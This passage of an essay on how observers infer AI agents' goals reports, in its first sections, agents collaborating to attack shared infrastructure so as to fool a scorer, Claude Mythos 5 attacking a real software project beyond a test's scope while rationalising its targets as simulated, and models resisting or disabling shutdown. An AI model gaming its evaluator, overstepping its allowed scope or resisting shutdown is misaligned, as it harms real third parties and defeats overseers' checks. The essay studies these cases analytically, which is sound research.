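METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. It found around 700 agents had joined the attack. It used AI systems to classify the reasons given by 100 of those that joined in the busiest hour.

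Of these 100 agents, 97 mentioned information about the program that would score them, or access to it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 mentioned getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials. METR's AI systems also judged that the main reason was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and the solutions or records for about 30%.

The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them and reject any they had not earned. They therefore wanted to know how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. An observer who thought they wanted solutions wrongly assumed that the answers were hard to get, when the hard part for these agents was making their answers look legitimate.

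As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check that worried the agents. An observer taking the teleological stance considers only the facts, so she could make little sense of all this effort. To understand it, she would also have to know what the agents falsely believed.

METR's figures are rough. Its staff had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they think the two main motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. OpenAI's first account was therefore more incomplete than false. But the two accounts suggest different precautions, because blocking access to the answers would not have removed the main motive that METR found.

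Ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance to shutdown, but they do not explain the attack. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and METR found no case in which an agent had concluded that it was an intended part of the test.

Some agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. One reasoned that it would learn nothing from an experiment itself, but that running it would be altruistic. Assuming that the group was looking for a way to fool the scorer predicts this behaviour better than assuming that each agent was only trying to pass its own test. Heider noted that descriptions of a group and of its members can both remain accurate across situations, but here the description of the group accounts for some behaviour that the obvious description of the members does not.

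### When the charitable reading fails

In the cases so far, observers mostly inferred too much or picked the wrong goal. They can also be too quick to explain bad behaviour as an honest mistake.

Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit such behaviour were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it attacked a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world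 harm.

The model was in a test with a simulated network, so perhaps it thought the people were simulated too. If so, it was wrong about the facts rather than willing to hurt anybody. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as still unsure in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

If the false belief caused the attack, the model should hold back when it can tell that real people would be hurt. AISI replayed the scenario in simulations, studied the model's behaviour and reasoning, and asked it about the scope of the test.

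*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar results for models from other companies.

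The charitable observer used the wrong noise model when she treated the attack as a mistake anyone might make with poor information. A lack of information cannot explain attacks in situations that the AI model itself described as harmful.

The food-truck model would lead her to the same mistake, because it gives the student's appetite no influence on what he believes. An observer using such a model will take a stated belief as a cause of the action. But an agent may also adopt a belief because it lets the agent carry on. In an earlier assessment of other incidents, Anthropic described something like this as biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

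One weakness of the replays is that they were simulations, so a model that thought its targets were not real was correct, whatever its reasons. It may have noticed the simulation and treated the harm as fictional. Its answers to direct questions are evidence against this, although a model may say something about harm when asked and not take it into account while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

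Anthropic's earlier assessment identified a second problem, which it called recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. An agent that wants to finish its task and gives little weight to anyone in the way would behave as this model did, so the behaviour also doesn't show that the model wanted to harm people. One could test for an aim to harm by giving the model an equally easy way to finish the task that hurts nobody and seeing which way it chooses.

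### Wrong goal or no goal

Perhaps some of these failures have no goal behind them at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) takes up a theory that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, according to which more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes them less well. The paper splits a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose somebody runs an agent many times, asking it to spend exactly 100 euros. If it spends 140 euros every time, its error is all bias, and it looks as if it is aiming at 140. If it spends 60 euros in half of the runs and 140 in the other half, it is right on average, and its error is all variance. If it alternates between 100 and 180, its error is half bias and half variance. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0, 1 and 0.5 in these three cases.

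Failures due to bias would look like an AI system pursuing the wrong objective, while failures due to variance would look more like industrial accidents. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew larger. If this holds for real systems, an observer who looks for a hidden goal behind each failure will often infer one that the system doesn't have, because some goal always fits a single run.

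The coin experiment is a clear case of bias, since the agent repeatedly went right. The AISI incident is harder to classify. If each run scores 1 when the model went beyond the scope of the test and 0 when it did not, nine such runs out of 43 give a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.17, so about 79% of the error counts as incoherence. But the arithmetic guarantees a high figure for any rare yes-or-no failure. If the failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the total error is *p*, so incoherence is always 1 − *p*.

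AISI nevertheless described the behaviour it saw as sustained. An agent can pursue an aim in only some runs and still be quite consistent in how it pursues it. Predicting how many of the next 43 runs will go wrong requires the failure rate. Once a run has gone wrong, ascribing a goal to the agent may be a better way to predict what it will do next.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, raise a broader doubt about how researchers infer the goals of AI systems. They reviewed work on AI "scheming", which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and compared it with 1970s research on whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too heavily on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory. They warn that research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

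The criticism applies more to some studies than to others. A transcript in which a model disables its own off switch is an anecdote, but Google DeepMind ran an experiment by making a series of changes to the instructions, and the results changed what many people would conclude from the transcript. METR's report is closer to description because it relies on what the agents wrote, and METR could not rerun the incident with the scorer's workings made public. AISI's replays are closer to an experiment because the researchers could recreate the situation and compare what the model did with what it said about harm.

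The complaint about theory is harder to answer, because few of these studies began with an agreed statement of how a model with a given goal would behave differently from one without it. The infant researchers had the principle of efficient action, which they could use to predict which test event should surprise the infant.

Summerfield and colleagues worry about seeing schemes where there are none, while Järviniemi and colleagues, who also work at AISI, worry about excusing behaviour because the model's output included a claim that it was only a simulation. A researcher can follow both pieces of advice by testing the innocent explanation as strictly as the sinister one.

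### Whether the goals are real

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend talk of goals because it predicts behaviour best. In three of the four cases, the check replaced one goal with another: going right instead of getting the coin, finishing the task instead of surviving, and understanding the scorer instead of stealing answers. Nobody made better predictions from the networks' mechanics. On Dennett's view, a system that people can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. But in each case, the goal that predicted better became clear only after somebody had changed the situation or read the agent's reasoning.

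Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for more than successful prediction. To judge whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, they examine whether the models have internal representations of the world and dispositions to act. They review several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something and, drawing on research into the models' inner workings, argue that the models meet key conditions of each.

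The shutdown tests are relevant to the second. A model whose compliance rises from 7% to 100% when a few sentences are added does not have a stable disposition to avoid shutdown, but it may still have one to do what the user seems to want most, which would explain the change.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend bibliotechnism, the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a photocopier or a printing press, which passes on information but creates none. They argue that a model's sentences may be new but can still inherit their meaning from the human writing it was trained on. This defence is harder to maintain when a model refers to something that no human text has mentioned.

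In METR's transcripts, one agent picked a new name for itself so that others would not confuse it with an earlier agent, and the agents used the name in their messages. METR's investigators at first mistook part of the name for a stage in one of the agents' projects. No human had given the name its meaning, so that meaning must have come from the agents' use of it. The simplest explanation is that the agent intended the name to stand for itself, though a defender of bibliotechnism could reply that it was following a human pattern for choosing usernames.

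Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. They conclude that the words are meaningless, however sensible they look to a reader.

If they are right, an agent that writes "this would tell us how the scorer works" has not stated a motive. METR could still use the sentence as evidence, provided that agents that write such sentences go on to look for the scorer. Mythos 5 shows that the connection between what an agent writes and what it does can fail even if the words do have meaning. It would tell a researcher that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in the same situation.
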